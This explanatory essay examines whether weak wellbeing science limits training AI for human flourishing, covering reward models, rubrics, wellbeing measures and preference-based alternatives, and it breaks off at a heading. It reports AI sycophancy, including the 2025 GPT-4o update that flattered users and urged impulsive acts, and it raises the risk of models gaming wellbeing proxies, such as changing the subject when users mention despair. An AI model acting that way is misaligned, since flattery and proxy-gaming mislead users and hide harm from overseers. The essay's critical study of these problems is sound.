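# How the weakness of wellbeing science limits training AI for human flourishing

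## What training an AI for wellbeing involves

Training an AI model for wellbeing means adjusting it so that its replies leave users better off, not merely pleased. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Flourishing is broader and includes character, relationships and meaning. In *Positive Alignment*, university researchers and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic ask developers to make flourishing a technical target alongside preventing harm (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026). According to the paper, more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, so a small systematic error in a model's advice could affect a great many people.

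To train an AI for wellbeing, a developer needs a training signal, a way to score one reply as better than another. Research on happiness offers many possible signals.

### How a chat model gets its behaviour

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, a stage called pre-training. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and notes on the calendar for 2009. A model with further training answered in two sentences.

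That further training usually starts with people, or other models, writing good replies to sample questions, which the model learns to imitate. A rater then sees two replies to the same message and marks the better one. For a message from someone panicking about a presentation the next day, Lambert contrasts a blunt reply (practise, sleep, stop overthinking) with a warmer one that calls the stress normal and suggests one quick run-through before rest. A rater who chooses between them is making a small judgement about what helps an anxious person, and nobody checks that judgement against how the presentation went.

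No company can pay people to rate every reply a model will ever write, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. It gives each reply a number. In the standard form, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their two numbers, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

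A gap of 1 predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts about 88%. Only gaps matter, so the scale has no meaningful zero. A high reward means that raters would prefer the reply to the alternatives, which may all be poor. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

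In practice the reward comes from several sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of them: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users, and in line with the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of the truth or the user's interests.) Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is its constitution for Claude. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and tests them against it. Staff have to turn a specification into example replies, instructions for raters or grading criteria before it can be used in training.

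A rubric is a set of written grading criteria, useful where a question has no answer key. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write seven to twenty criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, working from a reference answer. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The model in training then wrote sixteen replies to each prompt, and a judge model graded them. In one variant, the researchers turned the labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. The judge decided which criteria each reply met, and the reward was the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. In a second variant, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall mark. The second variant did best. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms,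 than training on a mark out of ten given without a rubric. In the method described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), criteria can also have negative weights, and a reply earns credit by avoiding what they describe.

### Rewards, evaluations and alarms

Developers can use a measure of wellbeing in this process as a reward, an evaluation, or an alarm. A reward changes the model directly, over many rounds of training. An evaluation helps people decide whether to release a finished model. OpenAI's evaluations include test sets, hands-on checks by staff, and small A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage patterns with other users'. An alarm tracks the measure on live traffic, and staff investigate when the measure changes.

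A wellbeing measure has to meet different standards depending on whether it is used as a reward, an evaluation or an alarm. A reward has to stay accurate while training favours any reply that raises it, including kinds its designers never imagined. An alarm only has to change when something has gone badly wrong, so a questionnaire too crude to train on may still be good enough for that use. Evaluations fall in between, because a developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest is also selecting for the score, though more slowly than training does.

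The same definitions can be used to train a model, test it and monitor it after release. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes guides to what good and bad replies look like when a user shows signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional reliance on the model. Outside mental health experts reviewed the guides, and OpenAI used them to teach the model and to track its behavior before and after release. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, automated grading rated the updated GPT-5 97% compliant with the guide, compared with 50% for its predecessor. These scores measure how well replies match the guide, not how users fared afterwards.

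### What wellbeing is, and how researchers ask about it

Philosophers have long divided over what makes a life go well for the person living it, and three accounts dominate.

Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering. On this view, a friendship or a promotion is good for someone only so far as it makes their experience more pleasant or less painful.

The preference account is the view that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, or would want if informed. On this view, a novelist who prefers ten miserable, productive years to ten idle, comfortable ones is better off with the miserable ones.

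According to the objective-list account, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. On this view, a recluse who is content without friends still lacks something good.

Laukkonen and colleagues add perfectionism, the view that a good life consists of virtue and the exercise of human capacities. For a developer, it works much like an objective list with character at the top. They would combine all of these theories rather than choose one. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, by Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo in The Gradient, surveys the same literature from an AI perspective. Lehman and Ngo say they were left confused about which theory was right, but they conclude that developers can proceed with imperfect measures because people broadly agree on many ingredients of a good life.

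Most of those measures are self-reports: a person answers questions about their own state or life. They fall into four main families.

| Family | What it asks about | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | A person's overall judgement of their life | "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" (0 to 10) |
| Affect | How a person feels at a time | "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" (0 to 10) |
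| Meaning and functioning | Purpose, relationships, competence | "I lead a purposeful and meaningful life" (1, strongly disagree, to 7, strongly agree) |
| Clinical symptoms | Signs of a disorder such as depression | How often in the past two weeks have you felt down, depressed or hopeless? (not at all, to nearly every day) |

The UK's Office for National Statistics asks the questions about satisfaction and happiness. The question about purpose comes from the Flourishing Scale, developed by the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues. The last question paraphrases one from the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire.

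The families only roughly match the accounts. Affect is closest to hedonism. Laukkonen and colleagues also place life satisfaction under hedonism, yet a person can be satisfied with a hard and joyless life. Scales of meaning seem to fit the objective-list account, but they measure whether people believe their lives have purpose, which an objective-list theorist would not accept as proof that they do. None of the four provides a standard questionnaire for the preference account. Developers have an apparent substitute in users' choices: which reply they rate higher and whether they come back.

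### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) says that OpenAI builds ChatGPT to help people "thrive in all the ways you want" and then return to their lives. The company says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more whether users leave having done what they came for. It says that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. It expects that if ChatGPT really helps users, they will want it to do more and will subscribe long term.

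OpenAI promised better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It had worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on rubrics for complex conversations, and was introducing reminders to take breaks. For questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, it wanted ChatGPT to ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer.

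Return visits are weaker evidence than the August statement suggests. Someone who opens ChatGPT every evening may find it useful or may have stopped ringing a friend, and the visit count is the same either way. OpenAI has guides on emotional reliance because the second case happens. It also matters how OpenAI uses the count. The August statement leaves open whether return visits feed into training. Three months earlier, OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things it compares in A/B tests, which would make them an evaluation. The Model Spec, as OpenAI summarised it in 2026, commits the company to optimise replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To apply that rule, someone has to decide which time on the site is beneficial.

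### Four routes from happiness research to a model's reply

Suppose magazines, textbooks and therapists' websites all report that keeping a gratitude journal makes people much happier, and the finding is wrong. (This example is hypothetical, not a summary of how real gratitude exercises have fared in replications.) There are four ways the error can reach a user who writes to an AI, "I've been feeling flat lately."

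A model can pick up weak wellbeing advice from its pre-training text. It is trained on the same advice thousands of times and learns that "keep a gratitude journal" tends to follow a question about feeling happier. Text that appears more often has more influence, and a correction in a specialist journal adds only a few pages against years of magazine columns. Later training may not remove the habit. Laukkonen and colleagues cite evidence that pre-training drives much of a model's eventual behaviour and can override later alignment training, although they also report that models with written constitutions counteract this fairly well. Lehman and Ngo want developers to add more material on wellbeing during pre-training, such as psychology books, biographies and supportive conversations. That would reinforce both the sound and the unsound advice in those books.

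Raters hold the same belief. A rater who has read the magazines may prefer a reply that recommends the journal to one that suggests ringing a friend, because the first seems better informed. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a belief that most raters share does not, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to replies that match it. Lambert describes how other biases, such as a preference for long answers or for agreement, pass easily from the data to the finished model in the same way. Users who click thumbs-up are no better able to judge the advice, since they rate it before trying it.

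A rubric makes the belief explicit. One for the "feeling flat" message might have four criteria, weighted on the scheme of Gunjal and colleagues: the reply recommends an evidence-based practice such as a gratitude journal (essential, 1.0); it asks how long the low mood has lasted (essential, 1.0); it acknowledges the feeling (important, 0.7); and it avoids offering a diagnosis (pitfall, 0.9). A reply that meets all four earns 3.6 out of 3.6, a reward of 1. A reply that meets the other three but suggests ringing a friend instead of an evidence-based practice earns 2.6 out of 3.6, or 0.72, and training will push the model away from it. A careless expert could write the first criterion, but so could a model that writes the rubric from a reference answer, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, if that answer mentions the journal.

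A mistake in a rubric may also affect behaviour the rubric wasn't written to cover. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model on a mix in which 5% of the data came with criteria for fifteen traits, including concern for human welfare. They present the traits as a starting point for research, not as an answer to what values AI should have. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 independent tests. When they confined the new data to health conversations, behaviour still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health. This is good news if the criteria are right, but it suggests that the effects of a bad criterion might spread in the same way. Mistakes in rubrics and specifications are at least easier to correct than those in raters' beliefs or the text a model has absorbed, because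 anyone with access can read the faulty line and delete it.

The remaining route is outcome surveys, which don't require anyone to believe that gratitude journals work. A developer asks users a month later how satisfied they are with their lives, then rewards the kinds of reply that preceded high answers. The method is attractive because an honest survey should reveal whether journals do nothing. But a month of listing good things might change how people answer the question without changing how their lives are going. Training would reward the higher answers either way, so the model would learn to recommend journals to everyone, based on what looks like the best evidence available.

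Training an AI for wellbeing is also hard because wellbeing changes slowly while AI systems optimise quickly, as *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) points out. Lehman and Ngo observe that no developer can wait decades for feedback. They propose using short-term proxies that research has validated against long-term wellbeing, but warn against optimising directly for any such measure. OpenAI has already said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it was revising its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

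Training an AI for wellbeing raises three problems, and any of them could undermine the case for the gratitude journal. The first is defining wellbeing. A journal might improve a person's mood without bringing them closer to what they want from life, or to anything on an objective list. The second is measuring it. If people's ratings rise by half a point on a ten-point scale, their lives may have improved, or they may be using the scale differently. The third is finding out what raises it. Even with an agreed definition and a sound questionnaire, researchers would still have to show that people who start a journal do better than they would have done without one.

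## The case for making measured wellbeing a target

Several groups of researchers want developers to make wellbeing a target, though they accept that people disagree about what it is and that its measures are imperfect. Their reasons are that people already ask AI models about their relationships and hardest decisions, and that they think the present targets are worse. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that developers built assistants to satisfy users and now give these assistants jobs "where pleasing can be counterproductive". They point out that a caring mentor does not call every idea good.

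### The analogy with positive psychology

Laukkonen and colleagues base their case on the history of psychology. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists concentrated on disorders and got better at diagnosing and treating them. But nobody can learn what a good life is from a questionnaire that detects depression. Around 2000, Martin Seligman, Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and others launched positive psychology to study purpose, strengths and wellbeing. Laukkonen and colleagues think AI developers have reached a similar point. Models now refuse more than 97% of harmful requests, whereas the earliest ones refused almost none. They argue that preventing harm sets a minimum standard for a model's behaviour but doesn't give it a goal.

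Suppose a user asks every Sunday night for help with a resignation letter and never sends it. A model can polish the letter fifty times without breaking a safety rule, but a good adviser would eventually ask what is stopping her from sending it.

The claim about the missing aim is too strong. Developers also train models to write replies that raters prefer, which is an aim, though perhaps a poor one. Laukkonen and colleagues complain that users may prefer flattery to truth. They also describe the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic set out their models' character as "already rich in positive alignment". So the disagreement is about which aim a model should have.

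As part of the analogy, Laukkonen and colleagues also claim that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms as well as raise wellbeing, so training towards flourishing might prevent faults such as sycophancy that developers now fix one at a time. One of the trials they cite is reported in *Evaluation of a positive psychotherapy group intervention for people with psychosis* (Schrank, Brownell and colleagues, 2016). Patients attended weekly group sessions for 12 weeks on top of their usual treatment, and their symptoms and depression improved. But the trial's primary outcome, according to the public registry ISRCTN, was personal wellbeing, and scores on the wellbeing questionnaire did not clearly rise. The trial was a pilot, so it could have missed a real gain.

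Research on other treatments for severe mental illness is not much more encouraging. *Effects of psychosocial interventions on wellbeing in individuals with severe mental illness*, a systematic review, found a clear gain in wellbeing in five of 17 studies. In four of those five, the control group received no alternative treatment. No treatment that lasted four months or longer produced a reliable gain. Therapy for psychosis is very different from training a chatbot, but if the analogy holds, aiming at wellbeing might reduce harm without improving wellbeing much.

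### Changes at each stage of training

Laukkonen and colleagues propose changing every stage of a model's development, starting with tests that define what the developer means by flourishing. For pre-training, they want developers to remove bad text and also add good text, including constructive conversations, ethical writing from many cultures, and synthetic examples where real ones are scarce. Filters would have to distinguish politeness from moral depth, which is harder than spotting toxic language.

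In later training, they would score traits such as honesty and helpfulness separately rather than combining them into one number. They want reward models that can represent conflicts between values, such as honesty and comfort. They also want records of conversations with the same person over long periods, so that a model can learn when to resist requests that conflict with the user's stated goals. After release, the model's memory would track those goals and relevant history, such as how many times the user has redrafted a resignation letter, and the model would give long-term projects priority over impulses.

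Some of these methods exist and others are speculative, as Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge. Most require someone to first decide what counts as good. The memory system, for example, needs a way to tell an impulse from a change of mind. If the user who wanted to resign now wants to stay, she may be afraid to leave or she may have reconsidered.

### Short-term stand-ins for long-term flourishing

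Since long-run data are hard to collect, Laukkonen and colleagues look for short-term measures that could predict flourishing. Their main candidates come from self-determination theory, in which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci propose that people have three basic psychological needs. *Convivial Conversational Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as acting willingly, competence as feeling capable and effective, and relatedness as feeling a meaningful connection to others. A developer could ask users about these feelings right after a conversation and reward replies that lead users to report more of them.

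All three feelings can improve during a chat without the user's life getting better. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 users of conversational AI into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt an intimate bond with it. Users with closer bonds felt that their need for relatedness was better satisfied, but a user's group was only weakly related to loneliness. The study didn't assign users to different levels of closeness, so it can't show what AI companionship causes. Still, a developer who rewards an AI for increasing users' sense of relatedness might get users who are closer to the AI and about as lonely as before.

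Competence and autonomy have a similar weakness. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users often came to feel competent through the exchange itself, without professional expertise or knowledge of the situation behind that feeling. Users also felt self-directed when they reflected with an AI, although its replies could subtly reinforce what they already believed. Someone who leaves a chat feeling ready to confront her sister may be ready, or the AI may only have restated her side of the quarrel more eloquently.

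Researchers have already automated this kind of scoring. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far AI advisers supported or frustrated the three needs in conversations with seven simulated help-seekers. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on autonomy and relatedness, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the most support for competence. Some autonomy scores were at the bottom of the scale for all seven simulated users, where the scale can't detect further differences. Such scores are cheap enough to use in training, but these came from one model rating transcripts of simulated users, so they don't show whether a person would feel more or less autonomous.

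Laukkonen and colleagues offer a better candidate, "scaffolded success", in which the AI helps a user complete a task while building the user's skills to do it alone. A developer can check this by giving the user a similar task without the AI. This test would work well for tasks such as writing a cover letter, but badly for problems such as getting over a divorce.

### Rewarding outcomes that arrive weeks later

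Anderson and colleagues want AI providers to offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term wellbeing. Ordinary preference training would remain the default for tasks such as coding and summaries. In the new mode, users would choose a concierge who does as asked, a collaborator who thinks with them, or a coach who challenges them. Days or weeks later, the provider would ask willing users about outcomes such as regret or progress towards their goals. For studies, it could also use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

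A survey taken three weeks later doesn't show which of the AI's replies helped. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is reasonable to say once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the truth, and this harm wouldn't show up in a rating of any single reply.

The cheapest remedy they suggest is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty or see another person's side. At greater cost, a developer could train a second model to predict the chance of a good outcome from an unfinished conversation, then reward each reply by how much it changes that chance. If the chance rises from 50% to 60% after a probing question, then falls to 40% after empty reassurance, the question earns 0.1 and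 the reassurance earns −0.2. The most expensive method is to compare whole conversations and favour those that leave users with less regret.

If the extra rewards follow a formula known as potential-based shaping, they help training find the highest-scoring way of conversing sooner without changing which one that is. Anderson and colleagues recognise that shaping can't repair a badly chosen outcome. If users report less regret because the AI has taught them to excuse their own decisions, shaping will make training reach that result faster.

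In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also propose models that estimate a user's psychological condition from what the user writes, and they would use the estimates as limits or rewards in training. They note that ten mentions of depressive thoughts in one session may reflect curiosity, while one mention a week for ten weeks may point to a more serious problem. That is a good reason to use the estimates to flag possible problems, but using them as a reward is riskier. A model rewarded when users mention despair less often could learn to change the subject, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that a user's silence about a symptom doesn't prove its absence.

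### Combining many dimensions in one score

Other supporters want a much broader measure. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose "flourishing metrics" for AI systems and whole economies. The metrics cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Surveys are too slow and costly for many companies, they argue, so they would combine them with faster indicators such as healthcare records and workplace data. Overall flourishing, F, is a weighted sum of the six dimensions, and they would add it to an AI system's objective:

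R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is the usual target, such as profit or engagement, and α and β set how much each part counts. The paper also defines a "return on flourishing", the change in F divided by the resources used to achieve it.

A weighted sum permits trades that few people would accept. Suppose an AI companion raises users' emotional wellbeing by 2 points on a ten-point scale and lowers their relational wellbeing by 1.5. With six equal weights, F rises by about 0.08, so the companion counts as an improvement. Components of wellbeing do change unevenly in practice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans' scores on a Harvard flourishing questionnaire fell far more for happiness, health and financial stability than for meaning, character or relationships.

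Ruan and colleagues recognise this danger and would normally approve a system only if no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold and no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, among other conditions. In their hypothetical example, a company's AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but workers lose autonomy and find less meaning in their jobs. The company would have to redesign the system before expanding it. However, these safeguards are for people deciding whether to use a system, and the formula for R doesn't include them. The proposal is more convincing as an evaluation than as a training target, and Ruan and colleagues say it is not "a ready-made universal reward function".

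The Human Potential Index is broader still, with 33 constructs that include financial wellbeing, gratitude, flow and peak experiences. Bigony's *Empowering Tech Creators to Unlock Human Potential at Scale* describes how the index grew out of an attempt to improve an employee survey. Bigony, Jeff Smith and Scott Barry Kaufman released it in April 2022 for technology companies. Its supporters now want to use it to shape AI character, arguing that psychologists already have validated scales for what people need to thrive. For each construct, these supporters pair the survey questions with a behaviour to look for in a model's replies.

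A validated scale is one that researchers have shown, in some group of people, to measure what it is supposed to measure. Validation doesn't show that a gratitude scale can be used to grade a chatbot, or that people will be better off if an AI raises their gratitude scores. The index also includes both "healthy selfishness" and "compassion for others", and a model would need some way to choose when they conflict. Nobody has tested whether training a model on the index improves users' lives.

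### The argument for an explicit measure

These proposals differ in their details, but they share an argument that doesn't depend on any particular scale:

1. AI models affect users' wellbeing whether or not developers measure it.
2. Every training signal embodies some view of what is good for users.
3. People can correct the errors in an explicit measure, but not those in a hidden one.
4. Developers should therefore train models on an explicit measure of wellbeing, even an imperfect one.

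Models surely affect some users' lives, but the usual direction and size of the effect are unclear. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026*, 79% of 1,025 Americans reported that AI had a positive overall influence on their lives, and about 4% reported a negative one. These answers reflect what people believe AI has done for them, but people can't observe how their lives would have gone without it. Ruan and colleagues found little research on the causal effects of chatbots and call for trials in which some participants don't use AI at all.

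Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which people readily followed personal advice from an AI but their wellbeing did not improve. They take this as a reason to change how developers train models. The result could also mean that a few conversations, however good, barely change a wellbeing score, in which case a reward based on such scores would be mostly noise.

The claim that every signal embodies a view of wellbeing is partly right. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that safety rules contain value judgements that developers rarely acknowledge. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still help someone run a factory farm more efficiently. But a signal can contain values without a theory of the good life. Laukkonen and colleagues also discuss the argument of Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors that raters mostly judge replies by the standards of an assistant's role, such as helpfulness.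 An accountant can likewise find a client a legitimate deduction without a theory of the good life. Relying on the standards of a role works less well when a user asks whether to leave her husband, because almost any helpful reply will favour some idea of what would be good for her.

The case depends mostly on the claim that a measured target can be corrected. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up surveys are noisy and raise privacy problems, but they point out that the alternative is to train on engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. Writing a measure down does make it much easier to criticize than an assumption that thousands of raters share but never state. For example, Ruan and colleagues list divorce rates and birth rates among their indicators of relational wellbeing, and anyone who reads the list can object that some divorces leave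 both people better off.

However, people can sometimes correct a hidden error too. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT‑4o in 2025 after users complained, without measuring their wellbeing. Complaints can expose a fault that is obvious within days, but probably not a slow loss of friends or confidence. An explicit measure can also have hidden errors, as when the gratitude journal changes people's survey answers but not their lives. To discover such an error, researchers need separate evidence, such as reports from friends or records of what people did. Training adds a further difficulty because a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law.

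Even if all three premises were true, they would support measuring wellbeing and publishing the measure more strongly than rewarding a model for raising it. An evaluation is just as explicit as a reward, and people can correct the evaluation's mistakes before a model learns from them. Anderson and colleagues recommend a similar order, with follow-up surveys used first as evaluations and later, "where validated", as training signals.

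### Pluralism, missing evidence and paternalism

Laukkonen and colleagues concede that nobody can collapse flourishing into a single reward signal, and that many people will find any chosen target "somewhere between non-optimal and actually harmful". They argue that every attempt to define the good life centrally ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. They would instead let communities and users add their own values to a shared model. Parents, for instance, could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. But the company that trains the shared model still has to choose its data and default behaviour, and many users will never change the default.

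Supporters also acknowledge gaps in the data. Mitchell and colleagues note that private companies hold most records of long-term AI use, that many psychological scales have a Western bias, and that models which estimate people's states from text give only weak approximations.

They say much less about whether wellbeing findings hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. Laukkonen and colleagues cite the founders of positive psychology and self-determination theory but no critical work on replication, and Anderson and colleagues don't discuss the subject. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton on income and wellbeing but don't mention that Kahneman revised its main finding in 2023. Mitchell and colleagues come closest, but they worry about whether scales measure the right thing, not whether published effects are real. Relevant criticism was available.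 *The relationship between depressive symptoms, general psychopathology, and well‐being* recounts how White and colleagues re-examined earlier meta-analyses and found that positive psychology exercises had only small effects on wellbeing after accounting for small-sample bias.

This omission matters more for some proposals than for others. A developer who compares whole conversations by how users fare afterwards can learn from those users even if the published research is wrong. The cheapest methods, which are scoring replies for supposedly healthy behaviour and adding psychology books to the pre-training text, depend more on the published findings being right.

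Anderson and colleagues rely on consent to address paternalism. Users choose the mode, see a short reason whenever the model pushes back, and can overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. Consent also doesn't settle what should happen when someone asks for a coach on Monday and, tired of being challenged, tells it to stop on Thursday. If the coach carries on, the provider is enforcing Monday's wish against Thursday's. If it stops, the provider is deferring to the user's latest wish, and a developer might reasonably ask why it shouldn't train the model on users' wishes in the first place.

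## The case for following users' own preferences

A developer could train a model to help people get what they want, instead of measuring their wellbeing, and let them decide what a good life is. This approach appeals most to people who doubt wellbeing science, because the developer needs to know very little about happiness.

### The argument from user authority

Suppose that a user wants help accepting a job with a two-hour commute, and that research has shown long commutes make people less happy on average. The new office is five minutes from her mother's nursing home, but the model can't take that into account unless she mentions it. People usually know far more than a developer about their own money, families, tastes and past failures. They also have a stronger reason to get the decision right, since they have to live with it.

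The weakness of wellbeing science strengthens the case for following users' own preferences. A developer who overrules a user needs good evidence that the user is mistaken, and a small effect that other researchers may fail to reproduce is weak evidence. Even when an average effect is well established, many people don't experience it. But these doubts only remove one reason to think a developer would judge better than the user, and don't show that users are good judges of their own futures.

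A model can also act on a preference without a theory of wellbeing. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who believes in objective goods can agree that the model should help write the acceptance letter. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* takes roughly this approach. Users can override most default guidelines within fixed limits, and models should help them "make their own best decisions". OpenAI also wants models to give critical feedback when appropriate, so a model can follow a user's preferences without agreeing with everything she says.

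Supporters of a wellbeing target accept much of this. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast "consented guidance" with "technocratic imposition" and think users should choose whether a model looks beyond their immediate requests.

### Three claims about preferences

People who say that AI should follow users' preferences may mean any of three things:

- **Preferences constitute wellbeing.** This is the preference account, which faces philosophical objections.
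- **Preferences are evidence of wellbeing.** Whatever wellbeing is, people tend to choose things that are good for them.
- **Preferences carry authority.** People are entitled to run their own lives, even when they run them badly.

Suppose a smoker tells an AI to stop mentioning cigarettes. If preferences constitute wellbeing, the value of quitting for him depends on what he would want if he understood the risks. If preferences are only evidence, his choice suggests that he gets something from smoking that outsiders miss, but medical evidence could outweigh it. If preferences carry authority, the AI should drop the subject even if smoking is bad for him by every standard.

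The claim about authority is the hardest to refute with data, but it gives little support to training on ratings. A thumbs-up is not an instruction, and a reward model pools the ratings of many people. A stranger's taste for flattery doesn't entitle anyone to flatter the smoker. To justify training on ratings, a developer needs the claim about evidence, which is that replies people rate highly tend to be good for the people who receive them. The GPT‑4o episode and the experiments on sycophancy are both relevant to that claim.

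### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence over GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the model became more flattering. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

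OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, so the new reward probably increased sycophancy. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

Users' reactions also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the model. People in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users. It has since said it will add such tests and will block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good. In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities.

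The episode is stronger evidence against one way of collecting preferences than against using preferences in general. Some users gave the model's replies a thumbs-up, but user feedback also helped OpenAI realize within two days that something was wrong.

### Experiments on sycophantic AI

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how such flattery affects people. They first measured how common it is. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

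The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT‑4o for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person an AI that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

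After talking to the approving AI, people felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. A model trained on those ratings would have learned to give approval.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from flattery. In an earlier preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they told the disapproving AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would prefer a less harsh AI, even one that didn't flatter them. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who became more convinced they were right may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence that approval misleads people, because the Reddit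 community had judged the person to be at fault. The effects were also larger in those disputes.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison with a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those assigned an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 conversations over three weeks. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

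The two groups spent about as much time with other people. But the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. The researchers' analysis suggests that this comparison between the AI and people accounts for much of the drop in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic chat led participants to expect that making a friend, relative or partner understand them would take more effort.

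These effects are small. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure in the trial, and the AI's style had no detectable effect on participants' emotional wellbeing. The researchers also picked topics on which users were considering something unwise, so flattery had more chance to do harm than in most conversations.

Still, in another of the experiments, 500 people had short chats with all three AIs, without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. A choice of personalities, which OpenAI offered as part of its remedy, may therefore leave many users with a sycophantic AI.

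Someone who believes in user authority might see nothing wrong with that, since an adult may want a sympathetic listener. But these participants chose after three turns with each AI, without knowing how weeks of flattery might affect their view of their friends. Their choice shows what they enjoyed and is weak evidence of what they would accept if they knew.

Ratings from ordinary use raise the same question. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined Claude.ai conversations that had the potential to disempower users in ways they might regret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate when this potential was moderate or severe. The paper acknowledges that this could reflect either a flaw in short-term ratings or a lasting wish to defer to AI.

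### The critique in *Beyond Preferences*

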